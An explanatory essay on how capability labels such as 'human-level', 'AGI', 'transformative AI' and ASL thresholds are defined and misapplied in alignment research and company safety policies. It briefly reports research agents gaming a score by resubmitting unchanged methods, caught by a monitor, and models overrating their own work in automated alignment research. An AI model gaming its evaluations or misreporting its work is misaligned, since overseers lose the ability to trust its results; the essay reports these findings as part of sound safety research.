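# Ambiguous capability labels in AI alignment research and safety policy

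## What a capability label is supposed to settle

A capability label is a word or code for how capable an AI system is. Researchers and companies use these labels to specify which systems a method or rule applies to. "Human-level", "transformatively useful" and "superhuman" are labels from AI alignment research, which aims to get AI systems to do what their developers intend. "ASL-4" and "critical capability level" come from AI companies' safety policies.

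Alignment methods need capability labels because most of them work only within limits. In one common method, people mark a model's good answers, and the developer trains the model to produce more like those. This depends on people being able to tell a good answer from a bad one, so it may work for a model that writes short essays and fail for one that writes proofs too long for any available reader to check. A researcher who proposes the method should therefore state an upper limit, and "up to roughly human-level systems" is a typical way of doing so. If nobody can tell which systems the phrase includes, the limit is of little use, and readers may assume the method works on systems on which nobody tried it.

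Company rules need a capability threshold mainly because safeguards take money and time. Protecting a model from theft by a foreign state is expensive, and there is little point in paying for it if nobody could do great harm with the model.

### If a model can do X

Since 2023 AI companies have published frontier safety frameworks, policies that link dangerous capabilities to safeguards. The basic commitment is that if a model has capability X, the company will delay release or further development until safeguards Y are in place. Twelve companies had published such a policy by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, the organisation that introduced the idea. Nine of the twelve policies included capability thresholds, which describe capabilities that require the company to act if a model has them.

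The Carnegie Endowment's primer *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives an example of a commitment of the form "if a model can do X, the company must do Y". X is the ability to advise a malicious person, step by step, to the point where that person has a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon, such as a chemical or biological one. Y is a pair of restrictions. The company may offer the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and may store it only where terrorists are very unlikely to obtain its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can remove the model's refusals. Part of the appeal of such a commitment is political, because people who expect X next year and people who never expect it can sign the same text. But their agreement is useful only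 if both groups would recognise X when it came.

It is hard to tell whether a model has reached X. The ideal experiment would give people without expertise some basic equipment and the model, ask them to make and release the weapon, and compare them with a control group that lacked the model, but nobody can run it. Researchers can substitute harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty, which is slow and expensive. In 2024 most testers instead asked the model questions about chemistry and biology, which is much easier. A model that does badly on such questions is almost certainly far from X, provided the testers made a serious effort at elicitation (the prompting, tools, training and computing effort used to bring out what a model can do), but a good result is only weak evidence that a model has reached X.

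In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) proposed "limit evals", the hardest relevant tests that anyone could in principle run within a year or so. An example is testing whether a model can walk an amateur all the way through a safe task as difficult as building a weapon. A model could pass and still lack the dangerous capability in the real world, but there would be no practical way left to find out. Karnofsky therefore argued that the company should assume a strong possibility of danger and act on it. This means a company may have to act on a capability label before anyone has established that it fits the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) records similar cases with real models. In 2025 several developers applied heavier safeguards as a precaution, some because a model had set off an early warning and some because they could not rule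 out that further testing would show a crossed threshold.

### Uneven profiles

A capability profile describes a system more accurately than a single quantity would. It lists, skill by skill, what the system can and cannot do under stated conditions. Current models perform far above humans on some skills and below them on others, an unevenness researchers often call jaggedness.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) tested how low the low points go by giving 18 models 544 prompts that most people can answer without special knowledge. In one, the model has to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four close variants, so that a model cannot do well by getting one phrasing right. On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly. When they had to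 be right across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, the same five averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

Part of that drop is expected even if errors are random, because a model that is right 97% of the time gets four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time. More tellingly, the five models scored 100% when one success in four tries was enough, so they had the ability but did not use it reliably. Whether such a model is "human-level at counting objects" depends on whether the speaker means that it usually counts correctly or that it always does, so a profile has to state its conditions.

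Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting models reason for longer helped much less there than on text. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four attempts, so the exam is a collection of known weak spots and its scores are not error rates for easy questions in general. *HumanSightBench* (2026), another test from November, makes it less likely that this selection produced the visual weakness. It follows the principle that researchers should establish what people can solve independently of how models perform, and models still did consistently worse on its 2,876 perception questions than the easiness of the tasks would suggest.

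Words like "graduate" or "expert" are informative about people because one skill is often a fair guide to similar skills. *Jagged Intelligence*, an essay on AI testing in The Yale Review, argues that this inference fails for AI. Tests written for people also rest on unstated assumptions, for instance that the candidate has not memorised thousands of books. A bar exam result may therefore predict much less about a model than about a young lawyer.

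Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, offered a way to put a number on the unevenness. For each task they take the model's score x, subtract the human average μ, and divide by the human standard deviation σ, which measures how widely people's scores spread:

z = (x − μ) / σ

They cap z at a chosen limit, such as 3 in either direction, so that one extreme score cannot dominate the index. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of the z-scores across all tasks. An index of 0 means that the model has the same z-score on every task, so a model can have an index of 0 and still be worse than people at all of them.

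The worked example uses two tests. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2 on a mathematics competition where the human average was 6.24 and the standard deviation 3.5, which gives z = 1.99. On a set of visual puzzles it scored 41% against a human average of 64.2%, which gives z = −1.02. The average of the two z-scores is 0.49 and the index is 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, had z-scores of 2.29 and 0.47, an average of 1.38 and an index of 0.91. In one model generation, the visual puzzle score went from clearly below the human average to somewhat above it.

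Morris and colleagues present the figures only to illustrate the method. The mathematics test compares a model with experts, while the puzzles compare it with people in general, so the average of 0.49 combines its standing in two different groups. The mathematics test also has only 15 questions, so a perfect score gives a z of 2.5, and no model can score higher. Anyone who uses such a number to call a model "human-level" has already chosen which tests count and which reference group to use, meaning the people or systems that the label compares the model with.

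### Average, floor or peak

Even when the tests and the reference group are settled, there is still the question of how to reduce a model's profile of scores to a single word. Suppose three hypothetical models take tests of five skills, scored so that 100 is the level of the median worker in a job that uses the skill.

| | Coding | Mathematics | Writing | Long projects | Reading images | Average | Lowest | Highest |
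|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 104 | 101 | 108 | 102 | 105 | 104 | 101 | 108 |
| Model B | 190 | 160 | 120 | 70 | 45 | 117 | 45 | 190 |
| Model C | 150 | 80 | 60 | 70 | 55 | 83 | 55 | 150 |

Suppose "human-level" means a score of at least 100. If the label refers to a model's lowest skill score, only A is human-level. If it refers to the average, A and B are. If it refers to the highest, all three are. A is the only model that qualifies under every reading, yet it has the lowest top score of the three.

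Small technical choices also change the result. Capping every score at 130, similar to the cap on z-scores, lowers B's average to 99, just below the threshold. If the comparison is with an expert who scores 140 instead of the median worker, A no longer qualifies on any reading, while B and C still qualify on their best skill.

Each of these readings is reasonable for some purpose. Morris and colleagues use the floor, the general level below which a system does not fall, to decide how far a system has come towards artificial general intelligence. They also note that a system can be human-level on average with a profile of abilities unlike any human's. Someone concerned about cyberattacks would look at coding and worry about B and C. Someone deciding whether to leave a system in sole charge of a varied project would want A.

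### Three faults

The label "human-level" in the table has several distinct meanings. Somebody has to choose one and state it, since the scores are already exact and more precise measurement would not help. Labels are also ambiguous across company policies. In the frameworks tabulated in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Meta does not release a model whose risk it rates "High", whereas OpenAI may release a model with "High" capability once the required safeguards are in place.

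Vagueness is a different fault from ambiguity, because a vague label may have only one meaning but still have borderline cases. The 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which METR quotes, had a threshold for models able to "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make or obtain weapons of mass destruction and deploy them. Two careful people could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the help was significant. A numerical cut-off would settle the question, though it would be somewhat arbitrary. Some companies prefer qualitative thresholds. Microsoft, for example, defends them in its framework on the ground that they allow flexibility while the science is young. Karnofsky also thought loose wording was workable for the models of 2024, because a model that failed easy tests was far from the threshold on nearly any interpretation. This argument becomes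 weaker as models start to pass those tests.

A label can also have a moving reference, a point of comparison that changes over time, so that the same words come to describe different systems. An early Anthropic policy, quoted by Karnofsky, measured added risk against "today's baseline", such as search engines and textbooks. It is unclear whether "today" means the day Anthropic wrote the policy or the day someone applies it, which matters because search engines now give AI-written answers. Against a baseline that already includes AI, a new model could appear to add little danger while the total danger kept rising. OpenAI avoided this problem by fixing its comparison to the tools available in 2021. However, a fair control group must now use outdated tools, and the fixed date does not clarify when a model's assistance counts as "meaningful", which the same OpenAI threshold also requires.

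Human reference groups also change over time. Morris and colleagues compare models with unaided people, but the programmers and analysts whom a model might replace increasingly work with AI, and they can do more as it improves.

### What labels refer to, and what to ask of them

How a capability label goes wrong depends largely on what it refers to. "Human-level" and "superhuman" refer to human performance, so they raise the questions of which people and which skills. "Transformative" refers to an effect on the world, so the decisive evidence may arrive only after people have used the system. When researchers use one model to supervise another, "weak" and "strong" compare the two models. Researchers can easily test that comparison by giving both models the same tasks, but it leaves open how capable either one is, and this year's strong model may be next year's weak one. A code such as Anthropic's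 "ASL-3" refers to a standard of required safeguards. The company must separately describe the capability that calls for them, so a policy can be clear about which safeguards are required but unclear about when they apply.

Four questions bring out these differences, and they apply to every label in the sections that follow:

1. Which skills does the label cover?
2. What test would show that a model falls under it?
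3. Would the answer be the same in two years?
4. What decision hangs on it?

How strictly a capability label needs to be defined depends on what it is used to decide. A loose "human-level" in a paper's introduction does little damage, but a rule that uses the term to limit which models a company may release needs to specify a test for it.

The weapons threshold in the Carnegie Endowment primer does fairly well on three of the four. It explicitly determines who may use the model and how the company stores it. The primer outlines a test, the harmless laboratory task, though it is expensive to run. The skills are those of an adviser on a long practical project, such as spotting what has gone wrong from a photograph of the work. The uneven profile matters here, since a model with poor vision might match an expert on every written question and still fail to help the novice with the laboratory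 work. The threshold is weaker on whether the answer would be the same in two years, because the control group in the primer's ideal experiment has search engines and textbooks, and the primer does not specify what year they come from.

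## "Human-level" and the automated alignment researcher

People use "human-level" for at least four standards. It can mean that a system matches the median adult, matches a skilled worker at that worker's own job, can do any task a person can, or can do most of the work that people are paid for. These standards are far apart. A system could beat the median adult at drafting a merger agreement and still be useless to a law firm, because the median adult cannot draft one. No individual meets the third standard, because nobody can do every task that other people can.

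All of these readings are in use. In the comments on *Taboo "human-level intelligence"*, a forum post that recommends avoiding the phrase, one reader took it to mean the median person, and another took it to mean anything from the 10th to the 100th percentile of human ability at the task under discussion. The survey paper *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) used the skilled worker as its reference group. It defined "human-level machine intelligence" as the point when machines can collectively do over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them in 2019. The list of tasks comes from O*NET, an American database of occupations. This definition is unusually careful because it specifies the share of tasks and the source of the list, and its fixed year keeps the baseline from shifting once workers themselves use AI.

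"Artificial general intelligence", or AGI, has much the same range of meanings. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". METR's briefing *AGI* lists this definition with several others, including levels based on percentiles of skilled people and a purely financial test of $100 billion in profits. METR reserves the term for AI that can do nearly all non-physical work as well as an expert, including complicated projects that take months. If a system did most paid desk work only as well as an average employee, it would fail METR's definition but might come close to meeting OpenAI's.

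### Two wordings, 69 years apart

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) shows how much wording can matter even when two definitions seem to describe the same event. It reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI venues. Some questions concerned "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others concerned "full automation of labor", which arrives when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions excluded cases where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and both were about what is feasible, not what people will adopt.

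Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a curve to each respondent's answers and averaged the curves. The average reached 50% in 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (1,714 respondents) and in 2116 for full automation of labor (774 respondents). Two earlier surveys in the series also found a gap between the two dates. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the 2016 survey's estimate for full automation was 122 years away.

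| Survey | 50% chance of machines doing every task | 50% chance of machines doing every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | about 2138 | about 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

The order of the dates is strange, and so is the gap between them. If machines can do every task, they can do the tasks that make up any occupation, so full automation should be feasible by the time high-level machine intelligence arrives, but the forecasts put it decades later.

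Grace and colleagues do not know the cause, but they offer several possible explanations. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents may also have misread the question about occupations, for example by considering physical work for that question but not for the one about tasks, or by giving a date for adoption despite the instruction not to. The survey also led up to the occupations question differently, first asking when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then asking for an occupation likely to be among the last to be automated.

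The preceding questions seem the most natural explanation, though the survey does not establish this. When AI's capabilities are uneven, both definitions depend on the weakest one, but only one set of questions made respondents look for it. Respondents who had just named the hardest job to automate had a specific obstacle in mind, while those who read the abstract phrase "every task" may have thought of AI's general progress.

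The form of the question affected the forecasts even when the definition stayed the same. Half of the respondents estimated how likely the milestone was by given years, and half estimated the year in which it would reach given probabilities. For high-level machine intelligence, the 50% point was 34 years away in the first group and 17 years away in the second. The 2023 dates are now mainly of historical interest as forecasts, but anyone who quotes "when experts expect human-level AI" from such a survey still has to say which question the experts answered.

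### "Welcome to the AGI era"

In September 2026 people disagreed in the same way about a system that already existed. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and its president, Greg Brockman, told a press briefing, "Welcome to the AGI era." The case for this claim relied partly on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games run by the independent ARC Prize Foundation. People can solve all the games, but the frontier models that the foundation tested at the benchmark's launch all scored below 1%, R&D World reported.

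ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for Astra, which differ because of elicitation. The model scored 62.7% in the foundation's standard set-up, where it carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9% with an adapter that preserves its hidden reasoning between requests. The adapter may well be closer to how customers use the model, but as the software company MindStudio pointed out, OpenAI's launch chart compared the 99.9% with older models' scores from less favourable conditions. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

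This is strong evidence that Astra meets one definition of AGI. François Chollet, who created the first ARC test, defines AGI as a system that can efficiently acquire new skills outside its training data, and Astra did so in these games about as well as people do. It is much weaker evidence that Astra meets the definition in OpenAI's own charter, which concerns paid work. The Remote Labor Index tests paid work more directly. It gives AI agents real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and human evaluators judge whether the results are at least as good as a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a success rate of 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, a model released some months before Astra. That was a large rise from the best agent's 2.5% when the index began, but far short of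 the "most" work that the charter's definition requires. Astra was a stronger model, but it would have had to more than triple Fable 5's rate to succeed on half the projects.

The Next Web, in *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*, accepted the ARC result as a real jump and acknowledged that Brockman might be right. It also noted that OpenAI was preparing to list on the stock market, so Brockman stood to gain financially from the declaration. Two months later, the business professor Ethan Mollick called a newer Anthropic model "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI" (recorded in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*). "Jagged AGI" is more informative than "almost" AGI because it indicates that the model is weaker in some areas, though not which ones.

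### Whether to drop the term

The policy researcher Helen Toner argued in 2026 that such disputes are a reason to stop using "AGI". In her view, the term worked well when every AI system was built for a single job, such as filtering spam, because all the definitions described roughly the same distant goal. The best systems now meet some of the definitions and fall well short of others. The differences between definitions would hardly matter if AI abilities had improved together, but because they have improved unevenly, a system can meet one definition years before another. She suggested naming the milestone the speaker cares about, such as fully automated AI research, or AI that could keep itself running without people to supply energy and chips.

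The forum post *Taboo "human-level intelligence"* argues that "human-level" directs attention to the wrong abilities. An AI need not be a great composer or art historian to be dangerous. It also need not reach its results the way a human would. The first chess programs to beat grandmasters probably had worse positional judgement than their opponents, and won by searching through far more moves. Anyone waiting for machines to match human judgement at chess would have noticed too late that they could beat grandmasters. The post adds that "human-level" may make people think of consciousness, which is a separate matter.

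Defenders of the terms mostly grant that they are imprecise. One commenter on the post found "human-level" useful in hypothetical discussions, for systems that are neither obviously below nor obviously above people across a broad range of skills. The post's author replied that overtaking the median human is no more special than reaching an IQ of 95 or 107. Others say that people need some shorthand, that a familiar one is easier to understand, and that companies' habit of stretching "AGI" for publicity is a poor reason to give up a useful distinction between general and narrow systems. Replacing "AGI" may not help for long. Toner considers "superintelligence" still usable because it is far enough away, but one of her readers said people were already starting to stretch that term too.

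The defence is reasonable for conversation, where a listener can ask what the speaker means. It is harder to apply to a research goal, because people will later have to decide whether they have met it.

### OpenAI's target of July 2023

In July 2023, OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike, announced Superalignment, a new team whose goal was to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". They reasoned that people cannot reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves. If an AI system could do alignment research about as well as a person, OpenAI could use vast amounts of computing power to scale up that research and use the results to align more capable systems.

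The announcement was specific about resources and method. OpenAI would devote to the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by that date, and the team aimed to solve the core technical problems within four years. The plan had three steps:

1. Develop a training method that still works on tasks people find hard to judge, partly by having AI systems help to evaluate other AI systems.
2. Check the resulting model by automating the search for bad behaviour and for problems in its internal workings.
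3. Test the whole process by deliberately training misaligned models and confirming that the team's techniques detect them.

Sutskever and Leike were much less specific about the researcher. They did not say whether it had to match a new doctoral student or the best person in the field. They did not list the parts of the job it had to do, and alignment research includes choosing a problem, inventing a method, running experiments and deciding whether to trust a result. They named no test that would show the researcher had been built. "Human-level" is also an odd description of a system that a company means to run in thousands of copies, because even if each copy only equalled one good researcher, together they would do far more work than any human team.

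These problems were minor in an announcement meant to recruit people and set a direction, but they would have become serious when somebody had to decide whether a model was good enough to be trusted with the work. OpenAI dissolved the team before that point, less than a year after the launch. Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and the company moved the remaining members into other groups.

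Work toward the goal continued after the team ended. Leike joined Anthropic, where researchers now run agents that they call automated alignment researchers. In one study, these agents worked on the problem of using a weak model to supervise a stronger one. According to Latent Space, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, welcomed GPT-6 Astra as the "Automated AI Research Intern" he had wanted. By August 2026, there was also evidence on how well models do two parts of the job.

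### Finding a fix when there is a score

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents a task with a measurable goal. They chose ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours to fix it in a small open model of roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor and received a score. It posted the result where the other agents could read it, and began again.

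The score came from three to five public benchmarks for each failure. For each benchmark the researchers calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method had closed:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A model that starts at 0.6 and rises to 0.7 has closed a quarter of the gap. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these fractions, which is zero if any of them is zero, so a method could not succeed by improving two benchmark scores and leaving a third unchanged. A method also failed if it significantly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model.

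The agents made progress on all ten failures. The top method for each also beat the untrained model on a further benchmark that the agents never saw, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. A separate monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score, and none became a reported result.

To compare the agents with people, Chen and colleagues paid 28 researchers to propose methods for seven of the ten failures, with up to eight hours per idea. The researchers averaged two and a half years in AI safety, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. On all seven failures, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after the agents had searched for an average of 6.4 hours. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

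This does not show that the agents were better researchers. The people submitted one idea and never saw a score, while the agents' winner was the best of about 150 scored methods. Picking the highest of many noisy scores also inflates the winner's apparent performance. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both preserved the model's general abilities and scored above zero, but a researcher could plausibly have repaired such an idea after seeing the first result. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the problem, do not treat the comparison as direct, and note that stronger researchers at the leading companies might have done better.

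The unequal comparison may still be the relevant one for a company deciding how to get the work done. The agents cost about $4 an hour each in model usage, so five of them running for the full 48 hours cost $960, not counting the hardware for training. At the study's rate of $150 an hour, one person's eight-hour day costs $1,200. If an agent can make 150 attempts for the price of one human idea, it can find good methods without being good at predicting which will work.

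A further experiment came closer to the situation OpenAI had in mind in 2023, where one model helps to align a more capable one. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the slightly stronger Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, this early version of Opus 4.8 scored 65% on an automated behavioural audit covering the ten failures. The version Anthropic released, which had full alignment training, scored 72%. The audit covered only those failures, so the scores do not mean that the agent did nine tenths of the work of aligning the model.

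### Choosing between proposals when there is none

In Chen and colleagues' study, people had already decided which failures mattered and how to measure them. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested whether models can judge which of two proposed projects is better, a decision that comes earlier in research. Settling that by experiment would be expensive, so they used experienced researchers' judgement as the standard.

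Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety projects in response to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5, with four people assigned to each question. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The team kept only the 92 pairs of proposals where a researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had scored the two at least two points apart. Other researchers' scores agreed with these labels an estimated 77% of the time.

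The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with them 60% of the time. The lowest score was about 41%, and nearly all the models were statistically indistinguishable from guessing. With only 92 pairs, a model that guessed would usually score between 40% and 60%, so the ranking of the models means little, but the gap between the best model and the human estimate is harder to attribute to chance. Some of the models that scored near 50% were among the strongest available on general tests of AI agents.

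Part of the weakness may be easy to fix. Baig and colleagues found that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to. On the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions, Fable 5 reached 69%. A less excusable flaw is that reversing the order of the two proposals changed models' estimates by as much as 25 percentage points.

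The study gives no clear sign that general progress improves this skill, since Claude Opus 5 came out after Fable 5 but scored near chance. Baig and colleagues still think future models could close the gap, and Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% when it could reason for longer.

The human baseline needs as much scrutiny as the model results. Before discussion and filtering, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, so a model that guessed at random would have agreed with a given researcher almost as often as another researcher did. The 77% figure measures human agreement on pairs selected because one researcher had a strong and clear preference. Whether models are "below human level" at judging proposals therefore depends on which proposals they are judging, and the label has a definite meaning only where people agree.

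The researchers also worked quickly. In the first round, they had 90 minutes for 15 proposals, or six minutes each. One reader of the *TASTE* announcement objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. Agreement with experts is also an imperfect measure of correctness, since a model with better judgement than the ten researchers would lose marks wherever it disagreed with them.

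*IdeaTaste* (2026) found a similar result using a different standard. It gave agents the literature of four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025, had them write more than 90,000 proposals, and compared these with the papers that researchers in the same areas published in 2026. The agents fell well short of the human communities. They were better at finding the general directions researchers would take than at turning them into the specific approaches researchers pursued. A whole research community is a demanding reference group, and what it publishes is an imperfect guide to what was worth doing. Still, the result makes it less likely that TASTE's low scores come only from its small sample or its ten raters.

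So a model can be at or above human level at finding a training method that raises a given score, but below it at choosing which project to pursue. The difference in feedback explains much of this. Chen and colleagues' agents learned within about half an hour of training whether an idea had worked, and lost little when one failed. Someone choosing between two research proposals gets no such signal, perhaps for months, and cannot make up for poor judgement by trying 150 times. An "automated alignment researcher" needs both skills, so on the evidence of 2026 it is human-level only if the label refers to its strongest skill rather than its weakest.

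### Meeting an employer's standard

An employer has to judge performance on the job as a whole. The research group Epoch AI tried AI agents on three tasks from one employee's work in *How close is AI to taking my job?*, then published a larger test in November 2026. In that test, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work and graded the results by hand against the standard Epoch expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task.

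GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to the model behind Brockman's claim, averaged 65%, 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2. The two roughly tie on Epoch's index of ordinary benchmarks, so anyone who used that index to decide which models were "human-level" would have classed them together. On one task, the analysis of a data centre, two Claude models reached the level of a contractor but not that of staff, so whether their work was human-level depended on the reference group. The test covers one organisation with unusual work and high standards, and a firm with more routine tasks might get a different result.

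Hong found that models working on the research tasks reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings, which fits the earlier results. Chen and colleagues' agents did not stop at their first attempts, but their set-up required them to keep trying and gave them feedback after each attempt. Some of the ability in that study may therefore have come from the set-up that people built around the model.

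Models in Epoch's test also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a particular problem for alignment research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, argues that automated research could fail even if the AI doing it did not intend to sabotage it. Many of the tasks lack a clear standard of success and are hard for people to supervise, so the work could look convincing while containing critical errors that neither people nor other agents notice. A company would then train its next model with a faulty method and believe that it had succeeded. The 2023 plan called for AI systems to help evaluate other AI systems on tasks that people struggle to judge, but a model that overrates its own work is poorly suited to finding the mistakes in it.

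## "Transformative", "transformatively useful" and "early transformative" AI

Other labels describe AI by its effect on the world rather than by comparing it with human performance. The best known is "transformative AI", or TAI, which Holden Karnofsky defined in 2016 while working at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It means future AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. In Karnofsky's examples, AI might outperform people in a wide array of jobs, or contribute so much to science or engineering that some other transformative technology arrives far sooner. A system could therefore be transformative without having every human ability, which made the term attractive to people working on AI policy.

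### Electricity or the industrial revolution

By 2019 authors were using the term for very different amounts of change. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) compared Karnofsky's definition with three others in *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI*. Dafoe had written in 2018 of advanced AI that could lead to "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power". Zhang and Dafoe meant systems whose long-term impacts may be as profound as those of the industrial revolution. An earlier paper by Gruetzemacher and colleagues based its definition on whether AI had replaced people in a large portion of work, such as half.

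All four definitions leave much unspecified. "Radical" needs explaining as much as "transformative" does. The comparison with the industrial revolution is more specific, but it is unclear what would count as comparable. A share of work is easier to measure, but as Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone point out, it gives only a lower bound.

Karnofsky's definition also requires the AI to bring about the transition, while Dafoe's requires only that it be able to lead to one. If a developer built an extremely powerful model and never let anyone use it, the model could be transformative in Dafoe's sense but not in Karnofsky's.

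Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone proposed that the core of transformative AI is irreversible change in some important area of life. They described this change by how much of society it affects, how basic the affected parts of life are, and how large and sudden it is. Nuclear weapons, for example, suddenly and permanently altered conflict between great powers, but they affected fewer areas of life than electricity did. The paper distinguished "transformative AI", which would change society about as much as a single widely used technology such as electricity or the internal combustion engine, from "radically transformative AI", which would change it as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution.

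The distinction is useful, but it uses the old name for the lower grade. What Karnofsky called transformative AI in 2016 is *radically* transformative AI in this scheme, so readers who see "TAI" in a later paper must check which sense the author means.

Evidence for either grade may arrive too late to trigger a safeguard, because people can be sure a change was irreversible only some time after it happened. Whether a change happens also depends on more than the technology. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone give the example of mass surveillance, which is technically possible with enough money, but its spread depends more on politics.

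### Naming the abilities instead

In 2021 Karnofsky described a more specific kind of system, PASTA ("Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement"), which is AI that can do essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. He reasoned that such AI could accelerate progress enough to produce a transition on the scale of the industrial revolution, even if it could do little else.

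PASTA is easier to test for than transformative AI, because a researcher could in principle check whether AI can do each of the activities of science. But AI must be able to do "essentially all" of them, so one weak skill can disqualify a system. AI that found good training methods but chose poorly between research proposals would not qualify as PASTA, even if its work had already changed a field.

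Alignment researchers often need a label for less dramatic AI that is still capable enough to help with the problems more powerful AI will pose. AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has called such systems "transformatively useful". In a forum discussion, Greenblatt was asked what these systems could do and described a range. The least capable would be about as smart as decent software engineers and would speed up research and development about tenfold, with human bottlenecks preventing a larger gain. More capable ones would beat top human scientists at nearly everything, and the most capable would be slightly smarter than any human.

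This is much more informative than "transformative", but the range is still too wide to mark the limit of a safety method, since it runs from a system as capable as a decent engineer to one smarter than everyone who checks its work.

Sam Bowman, who leads a safety research group at Anthropic, used "TAI" in another sense in a 2024 checklist of what a leading developer would need to accomplish. He defined it roughly as AI that could be a drop-in replacement for people in every job that can be done remotely, including AI R&D. The checklist has three stages, which Bowman paired with Anthropic's safety levels. The best models are not yet TAI in the first stage, begin to qualify in the second but are not dramatically superhuman in most areas, and are broadly superhuman in the third.

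Bowman's definition depends on what AI could do, so a model could be TAI before it had changed anything outside the company that built it. The definition also requires more breadth than Karnofsky's. An AI that revolutionised biology but could not do an accountant's job might meet Karnofsky's definition, but it would not meet Bowman's.

The checklist often uses the term "early TAI", which most readers would take to mean the first systems that meet the definition. Greenblatt commented that some passages seemed to put early TAI *before* TAI. One is about systems that can "meaningfully automate large parts of research", a lower bar than replacing every remote worker.

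Greenblatt also found Bowman's description of the second stage hard to reconcile with the definition. Bowman wrote that AI would by then be greatly speeding up AI research, though not enough for an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI rapidly builds better AI. Greenblatt would have expected drop-in replacements for AI researchers to speed up the work more than tenfold, perhaps thirtyfold. If that is right, the definition and the description apply to different systems. Bowman had expected the second stage to arrive gradually and somewhat ambiguously, and he took his list of goals more seriously than its division into stages.

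### Employees who run three times faster

Greenblatt wanted a more precise way to refer to capability levels in discussions of misalignment, and proposed one in *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* (2024). It names systems by how much they multiply the labour that goes into AI R&D. A "3x AI" is as useful to an AI company as having its employees run three times faster. Several conditions make the comparison more definite:

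- The starting point is a company whose employees have only the AI systems that were publicly available in January 2023.
- The company can spend as much on running AI assistants as it spends on salaries.
- It has had a reasonable time to adapt, such as six months, and uses the AI widely. Its methods of fine-tuning and elicitation stay the same during that time.
- Only the software side of AI R&D counts, and the design of better chips does not.

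The fixed date keeps the point of comparison from changing, and the budget excludes systems that are impressive only at extreme expense. Greenblatt chose AI R&D because AI that speeds up its own development could quickly lead to much more capable AI.

A 5x AI speeds up research by less than five times because experiments also need computing power. An AI that writes the code in an hour does not shorten a training run that takes a week. People disagree about how much a shortage of computing power slows research, and Greenblatt preferred to measure labour so that the label would be mostly independent of that dispute.

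The post also gives rough guesses about what each level would be like.

| Level | How smart it would generally seem | Speed-up of overall AI progress |
|---|---|---|
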